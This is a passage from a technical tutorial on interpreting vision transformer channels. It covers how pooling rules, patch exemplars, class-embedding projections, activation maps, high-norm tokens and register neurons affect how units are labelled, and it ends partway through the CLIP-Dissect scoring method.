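The image that ranks highest for a channel can be A by maximum activation across tokens, B by mean activation, and C by activation at the CLS token. If A shows a small bird, B a field of grass and C a kitchen, three analysts using different rankings could describe the same channel as a bird, grass or kitchen detector, and each description would fit the top image in that analyst's ranking.

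Reading the channel at one fixed patch adds more possible rankings. The order is A, B, C at patch 1 and B, C, A at patch 4. In ordinary photographs, what appears at a given position changes from image to image, so such a ranking depends on where things happen to be in each image as well as on what the channel responds to. Fixed patches are more useful when the experimenter controls where things appear or is studying the effect of position.

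Accidentally including CLS in the pool can also change the ranking. If the maximum is taken over all five tokens, C scores 2.0 and overtakes B. The mean is less sensitive to this mistake, especially when there are many patches. With 196 patches, CLS has a weight of only 1/197 in the mean, but it can still determine the maximum.

Averaging a channel's activation over all patches dilutes a local response. In ViT-B/16, a value of 4 on one patch and 0 on the rest gives a mean of 4/196, or about 0.02, so an image with a faint 0.03 on every patch would rank higher. With the maximum, a single unusual token can decide the ranking, including one of the tokens with unusually large activations that appear on uninformative patches. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of patches because there are more values. A threshold set on 224 × 224 images, which have 196 patches, therefore shouldn't be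 reused on 384 × 384 images, which have 576.

One compromise is to average only the highest few patch values, for example 10 of the 196. In the toy case, averaging the top two gives 2.0 for A, 1.5 for B and 0.2 for C. This reduces the effect of a single outlier without hiding the response to a small object, but the number of patches to average is another setting to justify.

How informative the CLS reading is depends on depth. Before the first block, CLS holds the same learned vector for every image, so all images tie on every channel. It differs between images only after attention brings in information from the patches, and Raghu and colleagues' measurements suggest that it changes relatively little in the first half of the network.

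After the attention layer in the last block, tokens no longer exchange information, and the classification head uses only the CLS token. The block's hidden MLP units still have values at the patch tokens, but pooling those values over patches would describe responses that can't affect the class scores.

### A pooling rule hidden in code

The pooling rule in a paper sometimes differs from the one in its software, as with CLIP-Dissect, which labels units by comparing their activations with CLIP's scores for a list of words. In the paper, Oikarinen and Weng pool by averaging over positions. They describe extending the method to a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet as easy because it doesn't rely on the specifics of CNNs.

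In Oikarinen and Weng's repository, the function `get_activation` creates a hook, code that copies a layer's output while the model runs. The hook pools that output differently depending on how many dimensions it has.

| Layer output | Mode "avg" | Mode "max" |
|---|---|---|
| Four dimensions (CNN) | mean over positions | maximum over positions |
| Three dimensions (vision transformer) | token 0 only | token 0 only |
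| Two dimensions (fully connected) | unchanged | unchanged |

Token 0 is CLS in a standard vision transformer, so the patch tokens never enter the analysis, whichever mode the user sets. According to a comment in the function, it applies no pooling to transformer units, but the paper's short account of the ViT-B/16 experiment gives the layer and not the token.

This can mislead a user in two ways. First, someone might run both modes and compare the labels to see whether the pooling rule matters. For a transformer, both runs produce identical numbers, which the code saves under different file names, so the labels appear robust to the pooling rule even though changing the mode did not change the pooling. Second, the code reuses saved activations whenever a file with the expected name exists, as Oikarinen and Weng warn in the repository's instructions. A user who rewrites the hook to average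 the patches but doesn't delete the old files will get the CLS values again.

The toy table above can serve as a test of the hook. Given the table's values as an array of three images, five tokens and one channel, the original hook returns 0.1, 0.9 and 2.0 in both modes. If its transformer line is changed to `output[:, 1:].mean(dim=1)`, it returns 1.0, 1.5 and 0.1. Both versions of the line assume that the array lists images first and tokens second, which not every implementation does.

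Reading CLS is a reasonable choice for the layer that Oikarinen and Weng examined, because that layer is the encoder's output, right before the classification head. They were surprised that the most interpretable units responded to places such as kitchens and highways, although the model had learned from object labels. Reading CLS could explain part of this, because CLS summarises the whole picture. The result could also reflect the model itself, and there is no way to tell without a comparison using pooled patches. The same code would return CLS for an earlier layer too, where that choice is much harder to defend.

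Summarising a unit's response to an image as one number discards spatial information in CNNs too, so a high score for a picture of a zebra doesn't show which part of the picture produced it. Oikarinen and Weng call the unused spatial information the main limitation of their method and link it to difficulties with low-level concepts. For the early layers of ResNet-152, they switched from the mean to the maximum to match an existing set of human annotations. In those layers, the method gave the label "zebra" to a unit that probably detected stripes, and it failed to recognise a unit that responded to white backgrounds.

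### Patches as exemplars

A simple way to recover the location is to show patches instead of whole images. For channel $c$, the procedure is as follows.

1. Treat every patch of every image as a separate item with the value $A[i,t,c]$, leaving out CLS.
2. Sort the items and keep the highest, with at most one per image. Without this limit, neighbouring patches from a single photograph can fill the list.
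3. Convert the token number into a position. With a 14 × 14 grid and rows and columns counted from 0, the row is the whole part of $(t-1)/14$ and the column is the remainder.
4. Show the patch enlarged, next to the full image with the patch marked.

Token 100, for instance, lies in row 7, column 1, and covers pixels 112 to 127 from the top and 16 to 31 from the left.

Ranking patches, with at most one per image, gives the same order as ranking whole images by their maximum. Patch exemplars therefore need no new pooling rule. The analyst only needs to save the position of each maximum along with its value.

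*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives the main evidence that how exemplars are displayed matters. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer's residual stream in a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2, and asked people to interpret the features. Whole-image exemplars were often not enough, especially in early layers, because a feature there is often active in only a few patches, sometimes just one. If that patch contains the corner of a window frame, the whole-image exemplar might show a street, and a viewer is unlikely to guess that the feature responded to the corner.

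One feature in the first layer responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner was well aligned with the patch grid. It did not respond when the same corner was split across several patches. This pattern is obvious from the patches where the feature responds most strongly, but whole images would make it look erratic, since similar corners would appear in images with high values and in images with low ones.

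The reasoning is convincing, but the study doesn't measure how much the display helps, because the raters always saw the combined display and there are no ratings without patches for comparison. The display may also help more with sparse autoencoder features than with ordinary channels. The autoencoders in this study keep only a fixed number of features active at each token and set the rest to zero, which makes activity confined to one patch more likely. Early channels should still benefit somewhat, because their tokens have had little opportunity to gather information from elsewhere.

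In deep layers, a patch shown on its own can mislead because its token may hold information from anywhere in the image. A channel with a high value over a patch of sky may not be responding to the sky. Showing the full image beside the patch helps the viewer notice this. For late layers, the study's displays also included class labels, which the researchers found especially informative.

### What a whole token represents

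One can examine what all the channels at a single token represent together, instead of following one channel over many tokens. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) do this in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* by applying the model's classification weights to tokens they were not intended for.

The last step of a classifier multiplies the final CLS vector by a matrix $E$ with one row per class. Vilas and colleagues treat each row as the prototype of its class. Since the residual stream has the same width in every block, $E$ can multiply any token $t$ after any block $b$:

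$$p = E\,x_t^{\,b}$$

The result has one score per class. To measure how well a token represents the correct class, they sort the scores from high to low and compute

$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{|C|}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of classes and $k$ is the position of the correct class, counted from 0. With 1,000 classes, a token that puts the correct class first gets 1, and one that puts it eleventh gets 0.99. As the second example shows, a high average can hide many wrong answers. They therefore also report the *identifiability rate*, the share of patch tokens that put the correct class first.

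They tested seven models on ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with the object's pixels labeled, using five validation images per class for the main analysis. In the last block, the identifiability rate was 67.04% for ViT-B/16, 60.73% for ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, and 72.58% for the deeper ViT-L/16. The rate was lowest, at 52.09%, for a model that averages its patch tokens instead of using CLS. Ghiasi and colleagues had also found class information in the patch tokens near the output. In all seven models, the average scores of both CLS and patch tokens rose from block to block, with more variation among the patch tokens.

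Vilas and colleagues then changed the attention weights in ViT-B/32 to find out where this information comes from. When they set all attention between different patch tokens to zero, the identifiability rate fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. Cutting the patch tokens off from CLS made no difference. The patches therefore get their class information from one another, not from CLS. Some of the drop may occur because removing all attention between patches is a drastic change that puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, but that alone can't easily explain the contrast with the CLS result.

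Another experiment on the same model removed either the patches showing the object or those showing its surroundings, and measured the rate on the remaining patches.

| Patches measured | Rate with the full image | Rate after removing the others |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 71.91% | 44.70% |
| Surroundings | 56.24% | 38.68% |

More than a third of the background patches still ranked the correct class first after every patch labelled as the object was removed from the input. The model has evidently learned which surroundings go with which class. A strong response on a background patch in an exemplar can therefore reflect the class of the image, rather than a mistake in the map, even when the object is absent.

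Vilas and colleagues also report that the correct class ranked first in at least one patch token for a larger share of images than the models classified correctly. They conclude that misclassified images retain some correct information. Comparing these two shares somewhat favours the patch tokens, because an image has many of them and only one has to be correct, whereas the classifier makes a single prediction. The study also included a randomly initialised model, which scored significantly lower. A stricter control would count how often a particular wrong class ranks first in at least one patch token of the same trained model.

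A low score doesn't prove that a token lacks class information, since the information might lie along directions that $E$ doesn't capture. Vilas and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, separately for each layer and token position. In some inner layers, the probes identified the class more accurately than the projection did. They caution that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. As evidence, they removed tokens in order of their probe scores and found that the scores did not significantly predict which tokens the model relied on.

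The projection-based method did better in this test, but the two rankings used different kinds of score. The probe ranking was based on how well each token's class could be identified, while the projection ranking was based on gradients that estimate how much the correct class score at CLS would rise if CLS attended more to a token. The experiment therefore supports using the gradient method to find important tokens, but it doesn't show that a token's own identifiability score is a better guide than a probe's.

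### From tokens back to channels

The projection doesn't show which channel carries the class information, because each class score adds up contributions from all 768 channels. In a model with two channels and a "dog" row of (1, 1) in $E$, the tokens (2, 0) and (0, 2) both score 2 for dog, although they have no active channel in common.

The rotation argument from the previous section applies here too, because rotating the residual stream and $E$ together leaves every class score unchanged. This is an advantage for studying whole tokens, but it also means the class scores provide no evidence for one set of channels over another. One can split a class score into its 768 terms and find the largest, but a large term shows only how much a channel adds to that score on that image. Learning what raises the channel's value still requires looking at its activations over many images.

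Vilas and colleagues get closer to individual units by projecting the model's weights instead of its tokens. For a hidden MLP unit $j$ with output row $w_j$ in $W_2$, the product $E\,w_j$ gives a score for every class. In deep blocks, the class prototypes had significantly closer matches among these rows than among those of a model with random weights. On individual images, the top class of the second-to-last MLP layer matched that of one of the layer's five most active units in 50% to 70% of cases, for every model except the one that averages its patch tokens.

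This analysis shows which classes a unit promotes. Vilas and colleagues leave the question of which images activate it to future work. If a unit's top patches show striped fur and its output row favours "zebra" and "tiger", both kinds of evidence support the description. A mismatch doesn't prove the description wrong, because later layers may use the unit's output in ways that a direct projection misses.

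The method also needs a class matrix. Vilas and colleagues studied only models trained for image classification, so a model trained without class labels, such as DINOv2, would need a different output space or a separately trained head. Their formula leaves out the layer normalisation that a standard vision transformer applies before its head. Anyone repeating the analysis should state whether they applied it to the intermediate tokens.

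### What it costs to keep every token

It would be convenient to save all activations once and choose the pooling rule later. For the hidden MLP units of ViT-B/16 on 50,000 images, the size of the ImageNet validation set, with 2 bytes per value, this requires

$$50{,}000 \times 12 \times 197 \times 3{,}072 \times 2 \approx 726 \text{ GB}$$

Pooling to one number per image and channel removes the factor of 197 and reduces the total to about 3.7 GB. Several useful options lie between these extremes.

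| What to save | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| All 197 tokens, 12 blocks | 726 GB |
| All 197 tokens, one block | 61 GB |
| Mean, maximum and CLS value | 11 GB |
| The same, plus the position of the maximum | 13 GB |
| One pooled value | 3.7 GB |
| The 100 highest patches per unit, at 8 bytes each | 0.03 GB |

The fourth option is a good default. It allows all three rankings and patch exemplars with less than 2% of the storage the full array needs. The position adds one byte, which can distinguish 256 positions, and the model has 196 patches. The analyst can compute these summaries while the images run through the model and discard the full array after each batch. It is better to calculate the mean at higher precision and round it to 2 bytes only at the end, because early rounding can create ties and errors among small values.

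If full maps are needed later, a second run over the exemplars is enough. Saving all 196 patch values for the top 20 images of each of the 36,864 units takes about 0.29 GB. The second run must use the same image preprocessing as the first, or the maps won't match the saved rankings.

Methods in the style of Network Dissection also need a threshold computed over all positions. The means and maxima are not enough to compute it, but a random sample can be used to estimate it. Saving one randomly chosen patch token per image takes another 3.7 GB and gives 50,000 values for each channel. Of these, 250 fall in the top 0.5%, which is enough for a reasonable estimate.

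Keeping tokens separate takes more computation as well as more storage. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* averages over tokens when tracing connections between features in different layers, which makes the calculation about 200 times faster. The averaging loses information about how particular tokens interact, including the interactions between CLS and the patches. The paper uses single patches to find out what a feature responds to, but the average is adequate for finding out which features influence one another.

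### Choosing a reading and reporting it

For hidden MLP units in the early and middle blocks, the best starting point is to rank images by the unit's maximum activation over patch tokens and show the patch with that maximum beside each image. A second ranking by mean activation is useful because it brings out textures, backgrounds and other patterns that cover large areas. If the two rankings share few of their top 20 images, both sets need a description, and a label that fits only one set should mention which ranking produced it.

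In the last block of a model that classifies from CLS, a channel's value at the CLS token should come first. If the model averages its patch tokens before classifying, the channel's mean over patches is closer to what the head uses. A whole token is the better unit for studying what the model represents at some place in the image, whichever channels carry it. One channel at one fixed patch is rarely worth describing unless position is part of the question.

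Whichever reading is chosen, the exemplars and the test of the description have to use the same one. If the exemplars come from patch maxima and the test uses CLS values, the description may score poorly only because the two readings differ.

A report should let the reader reconstruct the score used in each ranking. One sentence can be enough, such as "We scored each 224 × 224 image by the maximum activation of channel 1,204 in the hidden MLP layer of block 7 of ViT-B/16, measured after the GELU across the 196 patch tokens, excluding CLS, and used single patches as exemplars, with at most one per image." For published software, the sentence should describe what the code returned on a small test array, not repeat the name of its pooling option.

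## Turning patch tokens into maps of the image

A map shows where in an image a channel responds. An analyst can compare it with labelled masks, as Network Dissection does for convolutional channels. The following procedure produces a map for a channel of ViT-B/16.

1. Record the channel at every token, then drop the tokens that have no place in the image. These are CLS and any *register tokens*, which are extra learned tokens that some models process alongside the patches.
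2. Arrange the remaining 196 values row by row, from the top left, in a 14 × 14 grid.
3. Find the threshold $T$ that only the top 0.5% of patch values in the whole probing set exceed.
4. Enlarge the grid to 224 × 224 pixels, with each value at the centre of its patch.
5. Mark every pixel at or above $T$ as active.
6. Compute the IoU with the concept's masks, after resizing and cropping the masks exactly like the images.

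Several mistakes here produce no error message. A model with four registers stored between CLS and the patches returns 201 tokens. Code that skips CLS and keeps the next 196 puts the registers in the first four cells, shifts the patches by four positions and loses the last four patches. Reshaping an array ordered by image, token and channel straight to image, channel, row and column also runs, because the number of values is the same, but it scrambles channels and positions. The correct order after reshaping is image, row, column and channel. In step 4, PyTorch's `align_corners=True` option places the outermost values at the corners of the image instead of at patch centres, which moves the edges of the map by about half a patch.

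Running the model on two images that differ only inside a single patch catches the first two mistakes. Their maps of the residual stream before the first attention layer must be identical everywhere except in that patch's cell.

Step 4 also differs from the method of Bau and colleagues, who place each value at the centre of its receptive field. After one attention layer, every token's receptive field is the whole image, so their rule would put all 196 values at the same point. Step 4 uses the patch centre instead, which assumes that each token still represents its own patch.

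### How finely a patch grid can outline an object

One patch of ViT-B/16 covers 256 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or 0.51%, so each image has 196 patches. The top 0.5% of values is therefore an average of 0.98 patches per image (0.005 × 196). Some images will have several active patches and many will have none.

Suppose an 8 × 8 pixel object lies inside one 16 × 16 patch, and the channel is active on exactly that patch. If the patch fills its whole square in the enlarged map, the intersection is 64 pixels and the union is 256, so the IoU is 0.25. No channel can do better on this grid, because a token has only one value for the whole square. The limit depends on the patch size, as the table shows for 224 × 224 images.

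| Patch size | Grid | One patch, as share of image | Active patches per image at the top 0.5% | Best IoU for an 8 × 8 object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 7 × 7 | 2.04% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 16 pixels | 14 × 14 | 0.51% | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| 14 pixels | 16 × 16 | 0.39% | 1.28 | 0.33 |
| 8 pixels | 28 × 28 | 0.13% | 3.92 | 1.00 |

The last column assumes that the object fits inside one patch, but with 16-pixel patches, a randomly placed 8 × 8 object fits only about a third of the time. If the object is centered on the corner where four patches meet and the channel is active on one of them, the intersection is 16 pixels, the union is 304, and the IoU is 0.05. If the channel is active on all four, the IoU is 64/1,024, or 0.06.

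Both values are only just above Network Dissection's cutoff of 0.04, so a channel could locate small objects as well as the grid allows and still not count as a detector after a few false alarms. False alarms are unavoidable for rare objects, because the threshold makes the channel active on an average of 0.98 patches per image, however rare the concept is. If an 8 × 8 object appears in one of every ten scored images, a channel that finds every one still has 9.8 active patches per object and reaches an IoU of only 64/(9.8 × 256), or 0.026. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the scored pixels can't reach the cutoff either, because the active patches cover only 0.5% of those pixels and 0.005/0.125 = 0.04.

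*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cutoff as surprisingly low and unexplained. The cutoff does need a justification, but on a patch grid a low IoU can come from the grid as well as from a poor match. It is more useful to compare the score with chance. A randomly placed mask covering 0.5% of the pixels has an expected IoU of about 0.0046 with a concept covering 5%, so a score of 0.04 is almost nine times as high. However, choosing the best match from a thousand concepts raises the IoU expected by chance, and shuffling the masks between images can be used to measure the increase.

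Bau and colleagues describe the IoU as comparable across networks, and Zhou and colleagues repeat this in their extended account. The claim holds between a CNN and a vision transformer only where their grids match, as they do for VGG-16's last convolutional layers. VGG-16's first layers produce 224 × 224 maps, so a channel there can trace a thin line almost exactly. A transformer channel that detects the same line just as reliably would score much lower. Averaging the convolutional map down to the transformer's 14 × 14 grid before setting its threshold makes the comparison fairer. Another option is to report the channel's score for each concept as a fraction of the best IoU that any choice of the same number of active patches could achieve.

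Interpolation complicates the comparison further. Take a single active patch with value $v$ whose neighbours are all zero, and let $\tau = T/v$. After bilinear enlargement, the active region measures

$$4\,(1 - \tau + \tau \ln \tau)$$

patches. A value 10% above the threshold leaves about 4 active pixels, one at twice the threshold about 157, and one at four times the threshold about 413. The active share in pixels is then no longer the 0.5% fixed in step 3. Interpolation can also lift the score for the 8 × 8 object above 0.25 if the object happens to lie at the centre of the patch, although the token's single value contains no information about that. Plain square blocks are the safer choice for scores. Smooth maps are easier to look at but suggest more precision than the model provides.

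### Does a token still describe its patch?

Ghiasi and colleagues tested whether a channel's activation at each token still reflects the matching image patch after attention mixes the tokens. For each channel, they took the images that activated it most and counted a patch as active if the channel's value there exceeded 0.5. They blacked out all the inactive patches, then a growing share of the active ones, and measured how much activity remained. If each token represents its own patch, hiding 30% of the active patches should remove about 30% of the activity. The decline was roughly linear in every layer except the last.

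The test supports alignment, but it doesn't measure where the remaining activity is. A layer that gave every token the same average of the visible evidence would also show a linear decline in the sum of activations. Such a layer is a weaker explanation for the count of active patches, because all its tokens would fall below 0.5 together. A stricter test would check that the remaining activity is on the patches that are still visible.

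Another of their experiments helps explain why the last block is different. They kept CLS out of the first 11 blocks of ViT-B/16, so the patch tokens exchanged information only among themselves. Just before the last block, they inserted a CLS token with the same value for every image. The model classified 78.61% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 84.20% normally, so one block is enough for CLS to collect most of what the classifier needs. Because the block processes all tokens with the same weights, the patch tokens also collect image-wide information, which fits the nearly uniform maps the researchers saw in that block.

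Later work trained a linear classifier to predict each output token's position in the grid. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) report these results for ordinary tokens in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, excluding tokens with unusually large vectors.

| Model | Training signal | Correct position | Average error, in patches | Error when always guessing the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
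| DINOv2-G | images only | 45.48% | 0.67 | 14.15 |
| DINOv2-S | images only | 28.05% | 1.07 | 14.15 |
| DeiT3-M | class labels | 7.53% | 4.29 | 5.35 |
| OpenCLIP-B | image captions | 6.76% | 3.87 | 5.35 |

A token's position can still be predicted from DINOv2's output to within about one patch. For the models trained on labels or captions, the predictions are not much better than always guessing the same position. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the difference to the part of DINOv2's training in which it predicts the content of masked patches, which rewards keeping local information. That is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking. The results concern whole output vectors, so they don't contradict Ghiasi and colleagues' evidence about single channels in earlier layers.

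For a classifier like ViT-B/16, maps from the last block are unreliable, and maps from earlier blocks are worth checking on the model being studied. One way to check them is a shift test, which uses two 224 × 224 crops from a larger photograph, the second starting 16 pixels further to the right. If a channel's map follows the image, columns 2 to 14 of the first map should match columns 1 to 13 of the second. The correlation over these 182 cells should be clearly higher than the correlation between the maps compared without the shift, which can be high if both maps are smooth.

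Passing this test doesn't prove that an active patch shows the concept. Vilas and colleagues found that background patches can indicate the right class even without the object, so a token may describe both its patch and its surroundings.

### High-norm tokens

In some models, a few patch tokens almost entirely stop describing their patches. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found these tokens while investigating why DINOv2 performed poorly in a method for discovering objects without labels. Its attention maps, which show how much weight CLS gives to each patch, had bright spots, many of them on plain background.

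The tokens at these spots had a very large *norm*, the length of a token's vector:

$$\lVert x_t \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_c x_{t,c}^2}$$

In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had an output norm below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150. These high-norm tokens began to separate from the rest around layer 15 of 40. They appeared only after a third of training, and only the three largest of six model sizes developed them. Darcet and colleagues compared patches right after the embedding layer and found that high-norm tokens arose mostly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

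To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens from the same network.

| Task | Ordinary token | High-norm token | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, correct | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Position, average error in patches | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
| Pixel reconstruction error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet class, correct | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft model, correct | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
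| Car model, correct | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

If a randomly chosen background patch had one of the long tokens, that token was thus often enough to identify the model of a car elsewhere in the picture. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network detects redundant patches, discards their local content, and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

Baxevanakis and colleagues replicated the pattern in the largest DINOv2 model and also found high-norm tokens in the smaller DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B. OpenCLIP-B had at least as many as the larger OpenCLIP-H. The original DINO and the small and base versions of DINOv2 had none, so size alone doesn't predict which models have these tokens.

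The evidence that these tokens lose local information is less uniform. In all four plain vision transformers tested, pixels were reconstructed less accurately from the tokens with the largest norms. In OpenCLIP-B, position predictions from high-norm tokens had a larger average error than those from ordinary tokens (6.38 patches compared with 3.87) but were exactly right slightly more often (8.19% compared with 6.76%), although the paper's text counts the model among those where high-norm tokens do worse. In DeiT3-M, predictions from high-norm tokens were better on both measures. The loss of position information is therefore well established for the largest DINOv2 model but not for every model with high-norm tokens.

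High-norm tokens can distort per-unit maps because there are so many of them. They make up 2.37% of all patch tokens, almost five times the share of values that pass a top-0.5% threshold. Suppose a channel has the value 4 on patches that show birds and 9 on most high-norm tokens. In an image of a bird against the sky, the channel then reaches its maximum of 9 on a patch of empty sky, which becomes the patch exemplar. The 9s more than fill the top 0.5%, so the threshold rises to 9 and the birds disappear from every map in the probing set. The channel may end up with the label "sky" even though, among ordinary tokens, it responds to birds.

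### Register neurons

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* traces the high-norm tokens to a small group of hidden MLP units. The researchers measured the largest patch norm after every attention layer and every MLP, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. The norm jumped after the MLP of layer 6 in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 and after the MLP of layer 17 in DINOv2-L/14. They then compared the hidden units' average activations on the highest-norm patch and on a random ordinary patch. Fewer than 10 units in OpenCLIP's layer 6 and fewer than 25 in DINOv2's layer 17 were consistently high on the highest-norm patch. The example activation maps of these units almost exactly matched the positions of the high-norm tokens.

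The paper calls them *register neurons* and finds them with a simple score. Let $O_i$ be the set of positions in image $i$ where the token's norm exceeds a threshold, and $a_{l,n}(i,p)$ the activation of unit $n$ in layer $l$ at position $p$. Over $M$ images, the score is

$$s_{l,n} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p \in O_i} a_{l,n}(i,p)$$

The candidates are the highest-scoring units in layers up to the one where the long vectors appear. The researchers used a norm threshold of 75 and the top 10 units for OpenCLIP, and a threshold of 150 and the top 45 units for DINOv2.

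A high score only shows a correlation, so they also changed the activations directly. For each register neuron, they copied its highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm moved to the chosen patch, along with the attention from CLS. Doing the same with random units had little effect, even when they used the register neurons' high values. This is strong evidence that register neurons control where the high-norm vectors appear, although the study leaves open whether attention layers or position embeddings also contribute.

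Exemplars can easily mislead anyone trying to describe a register neuron. The patches that activate it most are mostly uniform background, so "clear sky" or "blank wall" might seem a good label and could even pass a test on held-out images. But the intervention shows that the unit's main role is to set up a storage place, wherever that is. Some residual-stream channels can be mislabeled in the same way. In OpenCLIP, the register neurons' output weights were consistently large for certain channels, such as 408 and 579, so maps of those channels would largely show where the storage tokens are.

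No one has measured how often an ordinary unit's maximum falls on a high-norm token. Layer normalisation removes a token's length before the next MLP, so a long vector doesn't automatically produce a high activation. But if a few channels dominate the vector, high-norm tokens will give that MLP very similar inputs, whatever their patches show. A later unit may then be high on nearly all of them or on almost none, which is a reason to check each unit.

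### Checking for artefacts and removing them

The check starts with a histogram of patch-token norms for each block. A separate hump at the high end indicates artefact tokens, and the gap between the humps gives a threshold. A fixed percentile can't replace the histogram because it finds outliers in every model. For example, Baxevanakis and colleagues labelled the top 2% of tokens in each model as outliers, even in DINOv2-S, which has no artefacts.

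Measuring token norms only at the model's output can also be misleading. Baxevanakis and colleagues found a token in DINOv2-L that attracted a lot of attention from CLS but had no unusual norm at the output, and concluded that such tokens are not high-norm tokens. However, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports that the largest norms in this model drop in the last layer, and therefore identifies outliers one layer earlier. The token may well have had a high norm before the last layer.

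The analyst can count how many of each unit's top exemplars have their maximum activation on an artefact token. If these tokens make up 2.37% of all patches, about one of the top 40 exemplars should have its maximum there by chance. When the count is much higher, the analyst needs to choose a remedy.

| Remedy | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave artefact tokens out of maxima, thresholds and maps | The model stays unchanged | The map has holes, and the local information remains lost |
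| Use a model trained with registers | Patch tokens no longer have extreme norms | It is a different model with different units |
| Add a register at test time | No retraining | It changes some activations, and the analyst has to find the register neurons first |

Leaving the tokens out is the best default when the aim is to explain a particular model. Excluding them before setting the threshold matters because they otherwise raise it for the other patches.

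Darcet and colleagues proposed adding extra learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discarding them at the output, so that the model has somewhere else to store image-wide information. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared from all three types of model they trained, and ImageNet accuracy stayed within half a point. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts in DINOv2, though they used four. On the VOC 2007 images, the success rate of the object-discovery method rose from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT-III, but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% for OpenCLIP, so removing the high-norm tokens doesn't always improve localisation.

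A test-time register instead takes over the activations of the register neurons in an existing model. The researchers appended a token of zeros, moved each register neuron's highest activation there, and set the neuron's value on all other tokens to zero. On the same images, object discovery with DINOv2 improved from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version trained with registers. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 kept its 71.3% accuracy in classifying ImageNet images without further training. Zeroing the register neurons without adding a token lowered that accuracy by about 20%, so the model evidently needs to store these activations somewhere, though not necessarily in the image patches.

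### Position and patch borders

Even without artefacts, the map of a token-based model can depend on where an object falls on the patch grid. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, for example, a corner feature failed when a corner was split across patches. Moving a photograph by 8 pixels could make such a feature disappear from the map, even though the picture would look the same to a viewer. Gaps along an object's outline may therefore result from where the outline crosses patch borders rather than from a lack of response to outlines.

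One can test for this by repeating the shift test with every offset from 0 to 15 pixels in both directions, or with a sample of the 256 combinations. A unit whose maximum changes little is robust to the grid. If the maximum drops sharply at some offsets, the unit's description should mention the alignment, and its exemplars should show the patch borders. The study doesn't report how many features besides the corner detector behave this way, and ordinary hidden units may differ from sparse autoencoder features.

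Some features respond mainly to position itself. The same study identified them by the mutual information between a feature's activity and the patch position, a measure of how much knowing the position helps to predict whether the feature is active. With $f_p$ for the share of images in which the feature is active at position $p$, $f$ for its average over all positions, and $N$ patches, the formula is

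$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\left[f_p \ln\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\ln\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

A feature equally active everywhere scores 0. One that is active only on the whole top row of a 14 × 14 grid, in every image, scores 0.26. The researchers counted features above 0.05 as position detectors and found that the exact cutoff hardly affected the result. But a feature that is always active at exactly one patch and nowhere else would score only 0.03, so the rule can miss the most sharply localised detectors.

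In early layers, the detectors tended to respond to particular rows, columns or patches. In deeper layers their average maps were more diffuse, probably because attention had mixed the tokens. Later features also combined position with content. One in the fourth layer was active on the left side of objects, and the analysis linked it to sharper position detectors in earlier layers.

Position-selective units are easy to mislabel. A unit that is always active in the top rows will overlap with "sky" and "ceiling", and one active in the bottom rows with "grass" and "floor". Averaging a unit's maps over many images shows whether it favours some positions, but it can't separate position from content, because photographers tend to put objects in the middle and the sky at the top. Turning the images upside down separates them better. If the unit responds to sky, its active patches should move to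 the bottom with the sky, although the unfamiliar orientation may weaken the response. If it responds to position, it will stay active at the top.

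## Describing units in words

ViT-B/16 has 36,864 hidden MLP units, far too many for people to describe by looking at exemplars one unit at a time. Automatic methods either pick the best match from a list of words or generate a description. Both kinds can be applied to transformers, but almost all ratings of their descriptions are for CNN units.

### Choosing a word from a list

CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, needs no labelled images. Its inputs are the network, a set of probing images and a list of words, by default 20,000 common English words.

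1. CLIP turns each image $x_i$ into a vector $I_i$ and each word $t_m$ into a vector $T_m$. Their product $P_{i,m} = I_i \cdot T_m$ fills a matrix with one row per image and one column per word. In the code by Oikarinen and Weng, every vector has length 1, so the entries are cosine similarities.
2. The network processes the same images. The pooled activations of unit $k$ form a vector $q_k$ with one entry per image.
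3. A scoring function compares $q_k$ with each column of $P$, and the word with the highest score becomes the label.

The choice of scoring function strongly affects how many units are labeled correctly. Oikarinen and Weng tested several functions on the 1,000 output units of ResNet-50, where the correct label is the name of the class. They used the class names as the word list and the ImageNet validation images as the probing set. With cosine similarity between $q_k$ and the columns, they labeled 15.9% of the units correctly, compared with 95.0% for softWPMI, the function they adopted. They suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit.

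SoftWPMI is a soft version of weighted pointwise mutual information. It favours words that fit a unit's exemplars better than they fit the exemplars of other units in the layer:

$$p(t_m \mid x_i) = \frac{e^{aP_{i,m}}}{\sum_n e^{aP_{i,n}}}$$

$$S_k(t_m) = \prod_i \big[1 + r_k(x_i)\,(p(t_m \mid x_i) - 1)\big]$$

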